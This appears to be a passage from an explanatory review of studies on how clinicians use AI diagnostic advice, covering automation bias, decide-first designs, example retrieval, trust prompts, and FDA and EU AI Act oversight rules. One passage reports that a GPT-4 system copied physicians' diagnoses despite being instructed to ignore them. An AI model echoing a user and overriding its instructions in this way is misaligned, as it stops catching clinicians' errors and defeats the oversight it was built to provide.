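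*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 physicians did better when they saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

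These results don't show that deciding first is pointless, because the researchers didn't report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Deciding first could still protect people from a bad model, even if it makes them slightly less accurate with a good one.

The trial also showed that the physician's answers can sway the AI's. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's answers, but this didn't always work. If the AI copies the physician's diagnoses, it can't catch the physician's mistakes. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it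 receives the physician's answers. The physician could still commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### Giving clinicians something to check against

Another approach is to give clinicians evidence they can compare with the patient. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chest X-rays. If the AI suggested a collapsed lung, the system displayed four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed a collapsed lung. The 69 physicians in the study, including 25 radiologists, each read 12 X-rays, and the AI was right about eight of them. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

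| What physicians saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped a little when the AI was right, though each physician saw only three X-rays of each kind and the margins of error were wide. They made no difference when the AI was wrong. Physicians without AI did just as badly on those X-rays, so the cases themselves were probably hard and the wrong advice did little extra harm.

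The examples may also have failed to expose mistakes because they showed only the suggested disease. A physician who sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs can look for similarities with the patient's X-ray and will often find some. Seeing examples of the most likely alternatives too would help the physician rule the diagnosis out. That design would be closer to the study in Ud Din and colleagues' review that presented arguments on both sides.

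The guideline searches in Yan and colleagues' study also give clinicians evidence they can check, but with a different risk, that the model may misapply a real guideline. Of the 50 cases where physicians didn't prefer the reasoning of the model with tools, 15 involved real sources that it had misapplied. A clinician can quickly confirm that a guideline exists but needs some expertise to judge whether it applies to the patient.

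### Asking clinicians whether the AI is right

A simpler idea is to make clinicians consider whether to trust the AI's answer. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 patient histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

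Asking physicians whether the right diagnosis was on the AI's list didn't help. Those who answered the question got 41.5% of the cases right, and those who didn't got 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians said the right diagnosis was on the list 87% of the time when it was there, but also 64% of the time when it was missing. Asking people to judge the AI is of little use if they lack the information to judge it well, and these physicians had only three minutes per case.

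The physicians did much better when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% right, compared with 20.8%). Someone who recognizes the disease will get both questions right, so this difference does not show that well-founded trust helped.

Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the physicians needed warnings when they were trusting the AI too much. Such warnings had worked in an earlier experiment with simulated drones. Choudhury and colleagues' participants got something similar, because they learned after each case whether the AI had been right. But they showed no clear sign of getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones over the 21 cases. Their average trust fell in one series of cases and stayed about the same in the other.

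Longer training might work better, particularly if it taught clinicians which kinds of mistake a given model makes, but this has the least evidence of all. None of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a system or stopped reading its explanations. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, people with more than ten years of experience showed a larger gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations. That finding came from an exploratory analysis and concerns clinical experience, so it is weak evidence of what a training course could achieve.

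Of the four remedies, having clinicians decide before they see the model's answer has the strongest theoretical support. There is some evidence that it makes them defer to the model less, but no trial covered here shows that it improves their final accuracy. Showing clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis has produced better results, but in much smaller studies.

### What the law expects of the clinician

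US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations instead of relying primarily on the software. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images, so the exemption does not cover most of the skin and X-ray models in this field, however readable they are. The exemption matters more for systems that work from a patient's history or written record.

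The FDA's condition treats the opportunity to review a recommendation as protection against depending on it. The physicians in Sakamoto and colleagues' experiment had the full written history and still believed that most of the inadequate lists were adequate. The lists came without reasons, so the experiment does not directly test the condition, but it shows that a professional can fail to question a recommendation despite having the facts needed to do so.

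Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. The duties for high-risk systems have been delayed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

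Choudhury and colleagues' participants could reject any recommendation with one click, and the feedback repeatedly showed them that the AI made mistakes. These are two of the things Article 14 asks for, yet participants still accepted half of the wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that no evidence supports the assumption that any explanation will improve safety. A more informative rule would require manufacturers to report how often clinicians accept the system's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones, with and without the explanation.
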